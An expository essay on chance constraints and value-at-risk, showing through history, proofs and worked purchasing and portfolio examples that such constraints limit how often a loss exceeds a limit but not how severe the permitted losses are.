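# Why chance constraints say nothing about how bad the permitted failures are

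## Limits set before an optimiser chooses

A chance constraint is a rule for planning under uncertainty that lets a plan break a stated limit, but only with a small probability that the planner sets in advance. For example, a fund might have to keep the probability of losing more than a given sum at or below 5%. Engineers use such rules to design structures, banks have long applied them to trading losses under a different name, and machine learning researchers now impose them on robots. The rule restricts how likely a plan is to break the limit, but not by how much. How much that omission matters depends on the rest of the planning problem, especially how the planner chooses a plan.

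### The feasible set and the objective

An optimiser is any procedure, whether carried out by a computer program or a committee, that searches a set of possible plans for the best one. It uses an objective, which gives every plan a score, and a feasible set, which contains the plans that satisfy the constraints. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) observe in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* that almost every machine-learning problem has this form: find the solution θ in a feasible set Θ that maximises the objective f(θ).

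This kind of constraint only determines which plans are feasible. It permits or forbids each plan regardless of its score, and the optimiser then picks the highest-scoring permitted plan. A plan that satisfies the constraint comfortably has no advantage over one that barely satisfies it, because the margin does not count towards the score.

The alternative is to add the concern to the objective as a penalty, called a soft constraint. A large enough gain can then outweigh a breach, so somebody has to decide how much gain justifies how much breach. Thomas and colleagues point out that this decision takes extensive domain knowledge or further data analysis. A chance constraint avoids it, but whoever imposes the constraint needs to know the probability distribution behind the data, which is often unknown.

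Stanford's *Chance constrained optimization*, a set of lecture slides, contains a small example of the two-step process. An investor divides money among ten assets and wants the highest expected return. With no limit on the risk of losing money, the best portfolio has an expected return of 10.66% and a 20.3% probability of a loss. Now add the requirement that the probability of a loss be at most 5%. The first portfolio drops out of the feasible set, and the best of the remaining ones has an expected return of 7.51%. The investor has given up about three percentage points of expected return for the constraint. (Spreading the money evenly, incidentally, does badly on both counts, with an expected return of 3.41% and an 18.9% probability of a loss.)

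### What it means for an uncertain loss to stay within a limit

The loss L is the amount of harm a plan produces, on a numerical scale such as dollars, and a negative loss is a gain. L is random because it depends on weather, prices, other people's solvency and much else that the planner neither controls nor knows. Each plan has its own distribution of L. A violation is the event L > b, where b is the limit above which the constraint counts as broken. Severity is the size of the loss when a violation occurs.

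The instruction "keep the loss below b" is incomplete when the loss is uncertain. Royset (2024), in the survey *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, calls the problem ill-posed because the same plan stays within the limit in some outcomes and exceeds it in others. A planner could replace every unknown quantity with a best guess, but this ignores the uncertainty. Otherwise, the planner has to say in what sense the limit must hold. The table gives the basic choices, where P is probability and E is the average weighted by probability.

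| Constraint | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | The loss never exceeds a stated cap, in any outcome considered possible | L ≤ cap, always |
| Chance | The probability of a violation is at most the tolerance ε | P(L > b) ≤ ε |
| Expectation | The average loss is at most a fixed number d | E[L] ≤ d |

The worst-case constraint needs a list of possible outcomes and no probabilities at all. The planner looks at the largest loss anywhere on the list and requires it to be low enough, an approach that Royset refers to as robust optimisation. Everything then hangs on what goes on the list. A close relative does use probability, and requires that the loss stay under the cap "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the requirement in this form for the total cost that a learning system runs up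 over time. (Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and its "safe" branch adds limits on harm.)

A chance constraint relaxes the requirement that a condition hold "with probability 1" to "with probability at least 1 − ε". *Optimization under rare chance constraints* (Tong, Subramanyam and Rao, 2020) gives a typical modern statement. It defines a "bad event" as a quantity that depends on the decision and on chance, such as the stress on a column, exceeding a threshold. The probability of the bad event must stay below a risk threshold far smaller than 1, which may be as low as one in a million or less.

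An expectation constraint limits only the average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safety as an expected total cost of at most d, and warns that this does not guarantee that every run costs at most d. Computing the average exactly would take infinitely many runs, so the paper's experiments estimate it from a finite number.

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, illustrates the difference between expectation and chance constraints with an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. An expectation constraint requires the car's average energy use not to exceed the battery's capacity. A car that only just meets this requirement could run flat on half its trips. A chance constraint instead limits the probability of running flat to at most ε.

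A designer can sometimes build an expectation constraint that guarantees a chance constraint. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and aerial robots, does so over a run of T + 1 time steps. It assigns a value of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe step, where δ is the tolerance. Without discounting, these values sum to the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the expected sum is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, so the probability of any unsafe step is also at most δ. The converse does not hold, because a robot that seldom enters an unsafe state but stays there for many steps when it does can satisfy the chance constraint and fail the expectation constraint.

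### Heating oil and the cost of certainty

Chance constraints came out of the oil business. In *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958) studied how to schedule heating oil production. The problem involved uncertain weather and demand, several refineries, limited storage and minimum supplies. Symonds worked for Esso Standard Oil, and the other two were academics.

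Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) later gave the fullest account of the original aim in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*. ("Programming" here means planning, as in linear programming.) The client was Standard Oil of New Jersey. The first model treated the problem as a game against nature, in which the company picks the plan that does best against the worst possible weather. This worst-case reasoning attributed to nature a "clairvoyant malevolence" that did not seem to fit how weather behaves.

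Another, more practical difficulty was the company's policy of meeting all demand, which it held as the major supplier of a product of national importance. Some weather would create more demand than the company could meet from its own resources. It turned out that this had already happened several times, and the company had taken extraordinary measures, outside its control, to relieve the shortage. Read literally, the policy ruled out every plan the company had. The modellers introduced the chance constraint to express a policy as a rule that holds "almost all, but not all, the time".

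Charnes and Cooper (1959) presented the approach in *Chance-Constrained Programming* as a general tool for planning over time. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), they described it as permitting violations "up to specified probability limits". Hillier (1966) called the permitted probability the "allowable risk" in *Chance-Constrained Programming with 0-1 or Bounded Decision Variables*.

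A planner may want to allow some risk of a shortage because reducing that risk requires more stock. Suppose, with invented figures, that a winter's demand for heating oil follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 100 million gallons and a standard deviation of 10 million. To meet demand with a given probability, the company must stock the mean plus some multiple of the standard deviation, and that multiple grows as the allowed probability of a shortage shrinks.

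| Tolerance ε for running short | Stock required (million gallons) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 112.8 |
| 1% | 123.3 |
| 0.1% | 130.9 |
| One in a million | 147.5 |
| Zero | No finite amount suffices |

Hillier uses the same device in general form. For a normally distributed loss, P(L > b) ≤ ε holds exactly when the mean of L plus K times its standard deviation is at most b, where K depends only on ε. This replaces the probability statement with an ordinary inequality, called the deterministic equivalent, that a standard algorithm can handle. K is about 2.33 when ε is 1% and increases without bound as ε approaches zero.

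Real demand has some upper bound, so the last row of the table overstates the difficulty, but a practical difficulty remains. The optimisation software company LINDO says in its manual page *Chance-Constrained Programs (CCPs)* that a planner who insists on satisfying the constraint in every outcome gets a very expensive solution or no feasible solution.

Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in the tutorial *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, concede that modellers have little guidance on choosing ε. The Stanford slides give 10%, 5% and 1% as the values of general interest, and describe 0.1% as meaningless unless one is sure about the tails of the distribution, where the worst outcomes lie. A very small tolerance is therefore only as reliable as the planner's knowledge of very rare events.

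### The same constraint under another name

In finance, the value-at-risk (VaR) of a plan is the loss that the plan exceeds with only a stated probability. For a tolerance ε and a loss L, it is the smallest number v such that P(L ≤ v) ≥ 1 − ε. Sarykalin and colleagues list military, nuclear, aerospace and financial uses and note that the Basel I and Basel II banking rules relied on a version of the measure.

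Capping value-at-risk (VaR) at b is equivalent to the chance constraint P(L > b) ≤ ε. VaR is the smallest number x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ 1 − ε. If the chance constraint holds, then P(L ≤ b) ≥ 1 − ε, so b is one such number and VaR is at most b. Conversely, if VaR is at most b, then any loss at or below VaR is also at or below b. The loss is at or below VaR with probability at least 1 − ε, so P(L ≤ b) ≥ 1 − ε, which is the chance constraint.

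Take a plan with 1,000 equally likely outcomes, and line up the losses from smallest to largest. With ε = 1%, VaR is the 990th loss in the line. If that loss is $8,000, at most ten outcomes can exceed $10,000 and the plan satisfies a 1% chance constraint with that limit. If it is $12,000, at least eleven outcomes exceed $10,000, and the plan fails. Either way the sizes of the ten largest losses do not enter the calculation. (A related measure, conditional value-at-risk, averages the losses in the tail and so does take them in.)

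A limit on probability and the matching limit on VaR are equivalent, so they define the same feasible set. Stony Brook's *Case study background and problem formulations* proposes checking this numerically by maximising a portfolio's estimated return under each limit in turn, which should give the same best value both times.

### A purchasing agent

One example is enough to compare the constraints. A company leaves its ordering to a purchasing agent, which may be a person or a program. The agent chooses among plans that each specify suppliers, quantities and payment terms. The company supplies the objective, a score such as how much of its order list a plan is expected to fill. The loss L is how many dollars worse off a plan leaves the company than its budget allowed for, after late deliveries, faulty goods and lost deposits. L is negative when a plan comes in under budget.

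The company sets the limit b at $10,000 and the tolerance ε at 1%, so the chance constraint is P(L > $10,000) ≤ 0.01. In finance terms, the plan's value-at-risk at the 1% tolerance must be at most $10,000. If the company uses an expectation constraint instead, it sets d at $1,000 and requires E[L] ≤ $1,000.

The 1% applies to each plan separately. Charnes and colleagues distinguish individual chance constraints, which limit each constraint's probability of failure separately, from a joint chance constraint, which limits the probability that any of them fails. If the agent carries out 100 independent plans, each with a violation probability of exactly 1%, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To reduce that probability to 1%, the company would have to cut the tolerance for each plan to roughly 0.01%.

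## Why the violation probability carries no information about severity

To check a plan against the chance constraint, the purchasing agent only needs to know whether the loss in each possible outcome exceeds $10,000. Every outcome that breaks the limit therefore counts the same, whether it costs the company $11,000 or its whole business. Writing the constraint as an average shows where the size of the loss is discarded.

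### Scoring each outcome 0 or 1

Define an indicator 1{L > b} that equals 1 when the loss exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. Its average is 1 × P(L > b) plus 0 × P(L ≤ b), which is simply P(L > b). The chance constraint therefore has a second form:

E[1{L > b}] ≤ ε

An expectation constraint averages dollars. This one averages zeros and ones, so the dollar amounts have already disappeared by the time the averaging starts.

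*Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020) estimates the violation probability of plans for running a power grid by checking them against a large number N of random samples. For each sample it records a 1 if a generator would have to exceed its maximum output and a 0 if not, and then it averages the record. A generator that exceeds its maximum adds 1/N to the result, whether it is over by one megawatt or a hundred. For a joint chance constraint, the paper records a 1 if the sample breaks any of the limits, so a sample that breaks twenty limits counts the same as a sample that breaks one.

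The same form appears in machine learning. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, study learning systems that control buildings on a shared power network. The usual training method subtracts from the reward a penalty based on how far the system is from safety. They replace that penalty with the indicator minus the tolerance, so that the method enforces a chance constraint (with more weight on the near future). Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, point out the same equivalence for language models, where a response must reach a minimum score with at least a stated probability.

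*ON Integrated Chance Constraints in ALM for Pension Funds* (2015), a study of how pension funds match assets to liabilities, describes a chance constraint as covering only the "qualitative aspect of the risk", meaning whether the condition holds. Cherny and Madan (2006), in *Coherent Measurement of Factor Risks*, criticize value-at-risk for the same reason and add that credit analysts already describe a default by both its probability and its severity.

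### Changing the losses without changing the probability

The point has a short proof. Take any plan, with loss L, and construct a second loss L′ from it:

- In every outcome where L ≤ b, let L′ equal L.
- In every outcome where L > b, let L′ be any other number above b.

L′ exceeds b in exactly the outcomes where L does, so P(L′ > b) = P(L > b). Whatever the tolerance, either both plans satisfy the chance constraint or neither does.

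The second step allows any numbers above b. Adding a billion dollars to every violation does not affect whether the constraint is satisfied. The average violation can even be infinite without changing the probability of a violation. Suppose that whenever a violation occurs, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The company loses $20,000 if this takes one toss, $40,000 if it takes two, $80,000 if it takes three, and so on. The first case has probability 1/2 and contributes $10,000 to the average. The second has probability 1/4 and also contributes $10,000, as does every later case, so the sum grows without limit.

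The violation probability also stays the same if every violation shrinks to one cent over the limit. So if all we know about a plan is that its violation probability is 1%, its average loss in a violation could be any amount above b, or infinite.

In practice, something usually caps the loss. For example, a company with limited liability cannot lose more than it owns. But the planner learns this from the company's balance sheet, not from the chance constraint.

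### Three purchasing plans

Suppose the purchasing agent can choose among three plans, each of which usually causes no loss. Plan A has a 1% chance of losing $11,000, perhaps because of a late delivery. Under plan B, the company gets better prices by guaranteeing a supplier's debts, and there is a 1% chance that it has to pay $100 million. Plan C has a 2% chance of losing $11,000. The limit is still $10,000 and the tolerance is still 1%.

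| Plan | Loss if it goes wrong | Probability | VaR at 1% | Average loss | Chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $11,000 | 1% | $0 | $110 | Satisfied |
| B | $100 million | 1% | $0 | $1 million | Satisfied |
| C | $11,000 | 2% | $11,000 | $220 | Violated |

The constraint allows A and B but rules out C. I doubt any purchasing manager would consider C the unacceptable one, since B's average loss is about 4,500 times C's.

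Value-at-risk (VaR) necessarily gives the same result. Plan B loses nothing 99% of the time, so its VaR is zero. Föllmer and Weber (2015) say in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* that considerable risks can be "hidden" behind the threshold in this way.

The company could fix this for these three plans by choosing better numbers, but only because we already know what the plans are. With a limit of $20,000 and a tolerance of 0.5%, A and C never break the limit and B breaks it too often. A version of plan B with a 0.5% chance of losing $100 million would still satisfy the new constraint, and for any tolerance above zero, some version of B would satisfy it.

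### One dollar over the limit

The indicator jumps from 0 to 1 when the loss exceeds the $10,000 limit, so losses of $10,001 and $100 million both score 1. Suppose an insurer offered to cover most of the guarantee in plan B, so that the company would lose only $10,001 if the supplier defaulted. This would eliminate almost all of the harm but leave the violation probability at 1%, while covering two more dollars would reduce the probability to zero.

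The jump also produces odd results among plans that satisfy the constraint. A plan that loses exactly $10,000 every time has a violation probability of zero, so it passes. Carrying it out a hundred times would cost the company $1 million, compared with an average of $22,000 for the rejected plan C.

Lowering the tolerance does not always make violations smaller in practice. *Chance-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2017) finds the best operating plan for a simulated power grid at each tolerance from 1% to 15%, in steps of one percentage point. It then measures how far each plan exceeds each of the grid's limits on average, counting zero when the plan stays within the limit. The largest of a plan's averages generally rises with the tolerance, but it falls at some steps. The paper concludes that an operator who cares about the size of violations does better to control it directly.

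The general rise in average overshoot is weaker evidence that violations become more severe than it looks. The average includes zeros for cases without a violation, so it equals the violation probability multiplied by the average overshoot per violation. Raising the tolerance more or less automatically raises the violation probability, so the average could rise even if individual violations stayed the same size.

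### What the shape of the tail adds

The violation probability does reveal severity if the planner also knows the shape of the tail, meaning how quickly larger losses become less likely.

Suppose the loss has a normal distribution with mean zero, and the violation probability is exactly 1%. The limit must then lie 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so one standard deviation is about $4,300. The mean and standard deviation determine the whole distribution, including the part beyond the limit. In standard deviations, the average loss beyond the 99% point is the height of the standard normal curve at that point divided by the probability beyond it, or 0.0267/0.01 = 2.67. That is about $11,500, so under this assumption the permitted failures exceed the limit by only 15% on average.

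The assumption that the mean is zero matters. When a normal loss has a 1% chance of violating its limit, it exceeds the limit by about 0.34 standard deviations on average in the cases where it does. If a plan has an average gain of $1 million and a loss limit of $10,000, a 1% violation probability requires a standard deviation of about $434,000, and the loss averages about $157,000 when the limit is violated. Even someone who is certain that the loss is normal therefore needs to know its mean or its spread as well.

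Many quantities have heavier tails than the normal distribution. The standard model for these is the Pareto tail, in which the probability that a violation exceeds some larger amount x is

P(L > x | L > b) = (b/x)^a

The number a is the tail index. Doubling x divides the probability of a loss above x by 2^a, so a lower index means a heavier tail. The average loss in a violation is b plus the integral, over all x above b, of the probability that the loss exceeds x given a violation. For a above 1, the integral is b/(a − 1), so the average is a/(a − 1) times b. For a of 1 or less, the integral is infinite, and so is the average.

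The table compares four losses that all break a $10,000 limit with probability 1%.

| Shape of the tail | Median loss in a violation | Average loss in a violation | Share of violations above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean zero | $11,100 | $11,500 | Effectively none |
| Pareto, a = 3 | $12,600 | $15,000 | 0.1% |
| Pareto, a = 1.1 | $18,800 | $110,000 | 7.9% |
| Pareto, a = 1 | $20,000 | Infinite | 10% |

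A chance constraint treats all four identically. The medians also differ much less than the averages, so the shape is hard to learn from experience. A company whose plans each have a 1% violation probability would need about 500 plans to see five violations. If the tail index were 1.1, the chance that none of the five exceeded $100,000 would be about two in three.

*Optimization Under Rare Events* (Blanchet, Jorritsma and Zwart, 2024) studies what happens as the tolerance shrinks towards zero. The effect on severity depends on the tail of the loss distribution. With light tails, such as the normal, the amount by which a violation exceeds the limit becomes negligible relative to the limit. For a zero-mean normal loss, the ratio of the average loss in a violation to the limit falls from 1.15 at a tolerance of 1% to 1.04 at one in a million. With a Pareto tail, the ratio doesn't change, and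 for a = 3 it is 1.5 at both tolerances.

Replacing a chance constraint with a stricter constraint on the average loss in the tail can reduce the best profit a planner can achieve. With light tails, the ratio between the best profits under the two constraints approaches 1 as the permitted violation probability shrinks. With a Pareto tail of index a, the stricter constraint allows only 1 − 1/a of the profit, which is two thirds at a = 3 and one eleventh at a = 1.1. The planner has to scale the plan down by a factor of a/(a − 1) to bring its average violation within the limit.

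Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005) report in *Subadditivity Re–Examined* that most ordinary financial assets have a tail index between three and five. That would put the average violation at only 1.25 to 1.5 times the limit. But they also describe assets with far heavier tails, which hardly move most of the time and occasionally jump. Examples include a pegged currency that may devalue, risky short-term bonds that pay steadily until they default, and options that traders can construct to behave the same way. Plan B is of this type, so a tail index estimated from typical assets would be a poor guide to it, and nothing in particular steers an optimiser towards typical plans.

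### Several limits at once

A natural repair is to add more limits, with smaller tolerances for the larger ones. The company might impose all three of these:

- P(L > $10,000) ≤ 1%
- P(L > $100,000) ≤ 0.1%
- P(L > $1 million) ≤ 0.01%

Tabas and colleagues take a similar approach to systems with several safety conditions, giving each its own threshold and tolerance. A designer could also set several thresholds on a single loss, each with its own tolerance.

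The three constraints together rule out Plan B, which has a 1% chance of losing more than $1 million. They also limit how much the part of a loss between the lowest and highest limits can add to the average loss. The company has at most a 1% chance of losing each dollar between $10,000 and $100,000, so those $90,000 add at most $900 to the average. The $900,000 between the second and third limits add at most another $900.

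The three constraints, however, do not distinguish between losses above $1 million. The earlier proof applies with $1 million in place of b, because replacing every loss above $1 million with any other loss above it leaves all three probabilities the same. A plan with a 0.01% chance of losing $100 million satisfies all three constraints, and so does a plan with a 0.01% chance of losing $100 billion.

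The company could set the tolerance for the highest limit to zero, but this is a worst-case constraint, with the same difficulties that led the heating oil planners to give up on certainty. Or it could keep adding limits forever, which bounds the average loss only if the tolerances shrink fast enough. If each limit is ten times the last and each tolerance is a tenth of the last, every new band between limits can add another $900 to the average loss, and the total is unbounded. The constraints then permit a Pareto tail with an index of 1. If each tolerance is instead a hundredth of the last, the bands add at most $900, $90, $9 and so on, for a total of $1,000. The average amount by which the loss exceeds $10,000, counting zero when it does not, is then at most $1,000. To choose these limits and tolerances, the designer has in effect had to decide how to weigh the size of a loss against its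 probability, which a single chance constraint does not require.

### Why splitting an order can break the constraint

Ignoring the size of losses also affects how measured risks combine. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that any sensible measure of risk should have. One is subadditivity, which means that the risk of two positions held together should be no greater than the sum of their separate risks. VaR has the other three properties but is not subadditive.

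Suppose the purchasing agent must pay $100,000 in deposits. It can pay the whole amount to one supplier or $50,000 to each of two. Each supplier has a 0.9% chance of going bankrupt and keeping the deposit, independently of the other.

| | One supplier | Two suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of losing more than $10,000 | 0.9% | 1.79% |
| Probability of losing the full $100,000 | 0.9% | 0.0081% |
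| Average loss | $900 | $900 |
| VaR at 1% | $0 | $50,000 |
| Chance constraint | Satisfied | Violated |

Splitting the order leaves the average loss unchanged and makes the worst outcome 111 times less likely, which most people would call prudent. But it also makes some loss more likely, since either supplier might fail, and the constraint measures only the probability of a loss. So the agent has to put the whole deposit with one supplier. Each $50,000 deposit has a VaR of zero on its own, but the two together have a VaR of $50,000, so subadditivity fails.

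Föllmer and Weber describe in general how two risks can be acceptable alone but not together. Each bad event has a probability no greater than the tolerance, but the probability that at least one occurs is greater. For example, *Value-at-Risk, Expected Shortfall and Marginal Risk Contribution* notes that a single loan with a default probability below 1% has a VaR of zero, whereas a large enough pool of such loans has a positive VaR because some will almost surely default.

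The same thing can happen when losses vary continuously. Daníelsson and colleagues consider an asset whose return is normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except that with probability 0.9% it drops by a further 10. The asset's 1% VaR is only 3.1, because the probability of the drop is below 1%. A portfolio split equally between two such assets, with independent drops, has a VaR of 4.9, so it would look riskier than either asset on its own.

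When a company sets limits department by department, two purchasing offices could each satisfy a 1% chance constraint while the company as a whole fails it.

Daníelsson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that, for most practical purposes, a lack of subadditivity is not a good enough reason to abandon VaR. They prove that VaR is subadditive far enough out in the tail whenever the losses have Pareto-like tails with an index a above 1, even if the losses are correlated. For example, if two independent losses have the same Pareto tail, their sum is about twice as likely as either loss alone to exceed a given large amount. The VaR of the sum is therefore about 2^(1/a) times that of one loss, which is less than twice as much when a is above 1. The factor is 1.26 at a = 3, but it is 4 at a = 0.5, so the combined VaR then exceeds the sum of the separate VaRs. In their simulations, violations of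 subadditivity were common at a tail index of 1 and negligible or absent above it, except for assets that jump.

That seems right, and the case against chance constraints should not rest entirely on examples like the two suppliers. But subadditivity concerns only how risks combine, and a measure can be subadditive and still ignore severity. For two independent losses with a tail index of 1.1, VaR is subadditive, since their combined VaR is about 1.88 times the VaR of one. Yet when either loss exceeds its limit, it averages eleven times that limit.

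## What an optimiser does with the failures it is allowed

A chance constraint lets the optimiser violate a limit up to a set total probability. Each violation counts towards that total only by its probability, so the highest-scoring plan violates the limit in the outcomes where staying within it would reduce the objective most. Once an outcome counts as a violation, further harm in it has no effect on whether the plan meets the constraint.

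### Choosing which futures fail

Planning software often replaces the unknown future with a sample of possible futures. Suppose the purchasing agent draws 1,000 equally likely ones. With a tolerance of 1%, its plan may break the $10,000 limit in up to ten of them.

A common technique gives each future a switch z, which is either 0 or 1, and imposes L ≤ b + M(1 − z), where M is a huge number. The ordinary limit b applies when z is 1, but when z is 0 the limit rises to b + M, which is more than the plan could ever lose and so has no effect. Another constraint requires z to be 1 in at least 990 of the 1,000 futures. The solver sets the switches, so it chooses which futures, up to ten, are exempt from the ordinary limit. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten, and the solver looks for the choice that most improves the objective.

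The open-source planning package mpi-sppy uses switches of this kind. Its manual page, *Chance Constraints*, explains that a larger tolerance lowers the cost by letting the scenarios that are most expensive to satisfy fail. In the bundled example, a planner builds capacity to meet demand in ten scenarios, with a tolerance of 20%. The cheapest solution is a capacity of 80, which is too little to meet demand in the two scenarios where it is highest.

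The purchasing agent faces a similar choice. Suppose 30 of its 1,000 futures would break the limit. In 20 of them a late delivery costs the company $15,000, and in the other ten a supplier's bankruptcy costs it $2 million. The agent can insure against each future separately at a fair price, so $1,000 of cover in one future costs $1. In each future it insures, it needs only enough cover to bring the loss down to $10,000. Money spent on premiums can't go towards orders, so the agent scores higher when it spends less on cover.

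| Futures left uninsured | Premiums | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $300 |
| Ten late deliveries | $19,950 | $350 |
| Ten bankruptcies | $100 | $20,200 |

All three plans satisfy the constraint, and the agent picks the last one. It also will not buy partial cover against the bankruptcies, because halving those ten losses to $1 million would cost $10,000 in premiums and the futures would still count as violations.

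The agent could also make the ten bankruptcy futures worse by promising an outside party a further $10 million in each. At fair prices, it would receive $100,000 for this promise, which it could spend on orders. The violation probability would still be 1%.

### When the failures are the severe ones

The agent left the bankruptcies uninsured because they were expensive to insure, and their severity affected its choice only through that price. Suppose instead that a contract clause removes the bankruptcy loss for $50 per future, while the spare stock needed to avoid a late delivery costs $300 per future. The cheapest plan then pays for the clause in all ten bankruptcy futures and leaves ten late deliveries unprotected. In this case the permitted failures are the mild ones, and the chance constraint does no harm.

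An optimiser favours severe failures only if they tend to be harder to protect against or to come with higher reward. If severity is unrelated to both, the failures a plan allows will be no worse on average than the others it could have allowed.

Insurance creates the first link, because a larger loss requires more cover. The second link arises when someone pays the planner to take on a large loss. In plan B, for example, the supplier offered better prices in return for a debt guarantee. Both links exist in financial markets, which is why the most exact results about optimisers under chance constraints come from finance.

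### An investor with a floor

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, study an investor who trades a safe bond and several stocks until a fixed date. The investor maximises the expected utility of final wealth. Utility rises with wealth, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The chance constraint is

P(final wealth ≥ floor) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the tolerance. The limit on the loss is initial wealth minus the floor.

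The model assumes a complete market, so the investor can buy, or build by trading, a contract that pays any chosen amount in any state of the world. The state price is the cost today of receiving $1 in a given state, divided by that state's probability. State prices are highest when the economy does worst, because money is scarce then.

Proposition 1 of the paper describes the best plan when the constraint binds. It divides the states into three regions by price:

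- In good states, where the state price is low, final wealth is above the floor and varies with the market as it would for an unconstrained investor.
- In intermediate states, the investor buys exactly enough insurance to end at the floor.
- In the worst states, whose total probability is exactly α, the investor buys no insurance and ends well below the floor.

Raising wealth to the floor in a given state costs the shortfall times the state price, and both are greatest in the worst states. Since those states affect the constraint only through their probability, the investor lets wealth fall below the floor in the most expensive ones, just as the purchasing agent did. Any two investors with the same tolerance fall short in the same states if the constraint binds for both, whatever their wealth or attitude to risk.

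The investor pays for the insurance in the intermediate region by accepting less wealth in the other two regions. One of these is the region of worst states, where the constrained investor ends up poorer than an unconstrained one.

The size of the effect is easiest to see with logarithmic utility, for which every halving of wealth lowers utility by the same amount. Final wealth outside the insured region is then proportional to 1/ξ, where ξ is the state price. The table shows the solution for an investor who starts with $100,000 and has a one-year horizon, a floor of $90,000 and a tolerance of 1%. The interest rate is 5% and the Sharpe ratio (the expected return above the interest rate divided by its standard deviation) is 0.4. Basak and Shapiro use the same parameters in their charts.

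| | No constraint | Chance constraint | Full insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of ending below the floor | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| Average shortfall below the floor, counting zero when there is none | $5,100 | $550 | $0 |
| Average final wealth in the worst 1% of states | $39,500 | $35,300 | $90,000 |
| Wealth in a good state, relative to no constraint | 100% | 89% | 87% |

Here the constraint makes a shortfall far rarer and reduces the average shortfall by almost nine tenths. But it also makes the worst 1% of states worse, in exchange for saving about two percentage points of wealth in good states, which is the extra cost of full insurance.

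Under the constraint, final wealth never falls between about $40,000 and $90,000. If the market ends just slightly worse than the last insured state, the investor loses more than half of the floor. Basak and Shapiro point out that the plan is equivalent to full insurance plus the sale of a binary option that pays out only in the worst states. The investor in effect sells disaster cover to others.

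The gap also affects trading before the final date. When the market has fallen close to the edge of the worst region, the investor holds more stock than an unconstrained investor would, hoping a rebound will lift wealth back to the floor. If the market falls much further, a rebound becomes too unlikely to be worth betting on, and the holding returns to the unconstrained level.

In the worst region, the constrained investor is poorer at any given state price. But the two investors reach a given low level of wealth in different states, so comparing them state by state does not settle which has the larger expected losses. Proposition 2 instead compares how far each investor falls, on average, below the wealth at which the uninsured region begins (about $40,000 in the example), counting zero when wealth is above that level. This average shortfall is at least as large with the constraint as without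 it, whether or not the dollars are weighted by state prices. The proof assumes constant relative risk aversion (a family of utility functions that includes the logarithm), a constant interest rate and a constant Sharpe ratio.

### How much larger the losses are

Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected loss instead. They multiply the shortfall below the floor in each state by the state price, then cap the average. This belongs to a wider class of constraints that depend on the size of a violation.

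Under the expected-loss limit, every extra dollar of shortfall uses up some of the allowance. The investor still lets wealth fall below the floor in the most expensive states, but now partly insures against them and ends up at least as rich there as an unconstrained investor. Wealth does not drop suddenly between neighbouring states, and the investor never holds a larger share of wealth in stocks than an unconstrained investor would.

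The paper tabulates the losses under the chance constraint as a percentage of those under the expected-loss limit. Both are present values over the same worst states, which the chance-constrained investor leaves uninsured. The table covers 81 combinations: relative risk aversion of 0.5, 1 or 2, where 1 is logarithmic utility; a tolerance of 1%, 2.5% or 5%; a loss cap of 0.5%, 1% or 2% of initial wealth; and a horizon of three months, six months or a year. The floor is always 90% of initial wealth, the interest rate 5% and the Sharpe ratio 0.4.

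The percentages range from 101% to 1,605%. With logarithmic utility, a three-month horizon, a 5% tolerance and a 1% loss cap, the figure is 192%, so the chance constraint leads to almost twice the loss.

Across the 81 cases, losses in the worst states are only 1% to 10% larger under the chance constraint than for an investor with no constraint. That difference is the harm the chance constraint adds. The ratios above are much larger mainly because the expected-loss limit reduces losses in the worst states and the chance constraint does not, so they do not measure this added harm.

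Some of the ratios also compare a loose limit with a tight one. In the 192% case, the chance-constrained investor's losses have a present value of 1.7% of initial wealth, against a cap of 1% for the other investor. Basak and Shapiro report enough detail to pick out fairer pairs, in which the total losses are similar. For logarithmic utility and a three-month horizon, these are:

| Tolerance | Present value of losses under the chance constraint | Loss cap | Loss ratio in the worst states |
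|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 196% |
| 2.5% | 1.1% | 1% | 157% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 2% | 131% |

The expected-loss limit still does better in the worst states when the totals roughly match, but by a factor of less than two.

Basak and Shapiro suggest that their model might help explain the large losses of banks and hedge funds in August 1998, when many of them reportedly relied on VaR. An increase of at most 10% would be a small part of such losses. The effect of VaR limits on market prices may matter more. In the model, the limits make stocks more volatile in falling markets and less volatile in rising ones.

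### Checking the limit as trading goes on

The investor in this model meets the chance constraint as calculated on the first day. If the market then falls, the probability of ending below the floor may rise to 50%, and the constraint does not force the investor to sell. Banks, by contrast, recalculate VaR at least daily.

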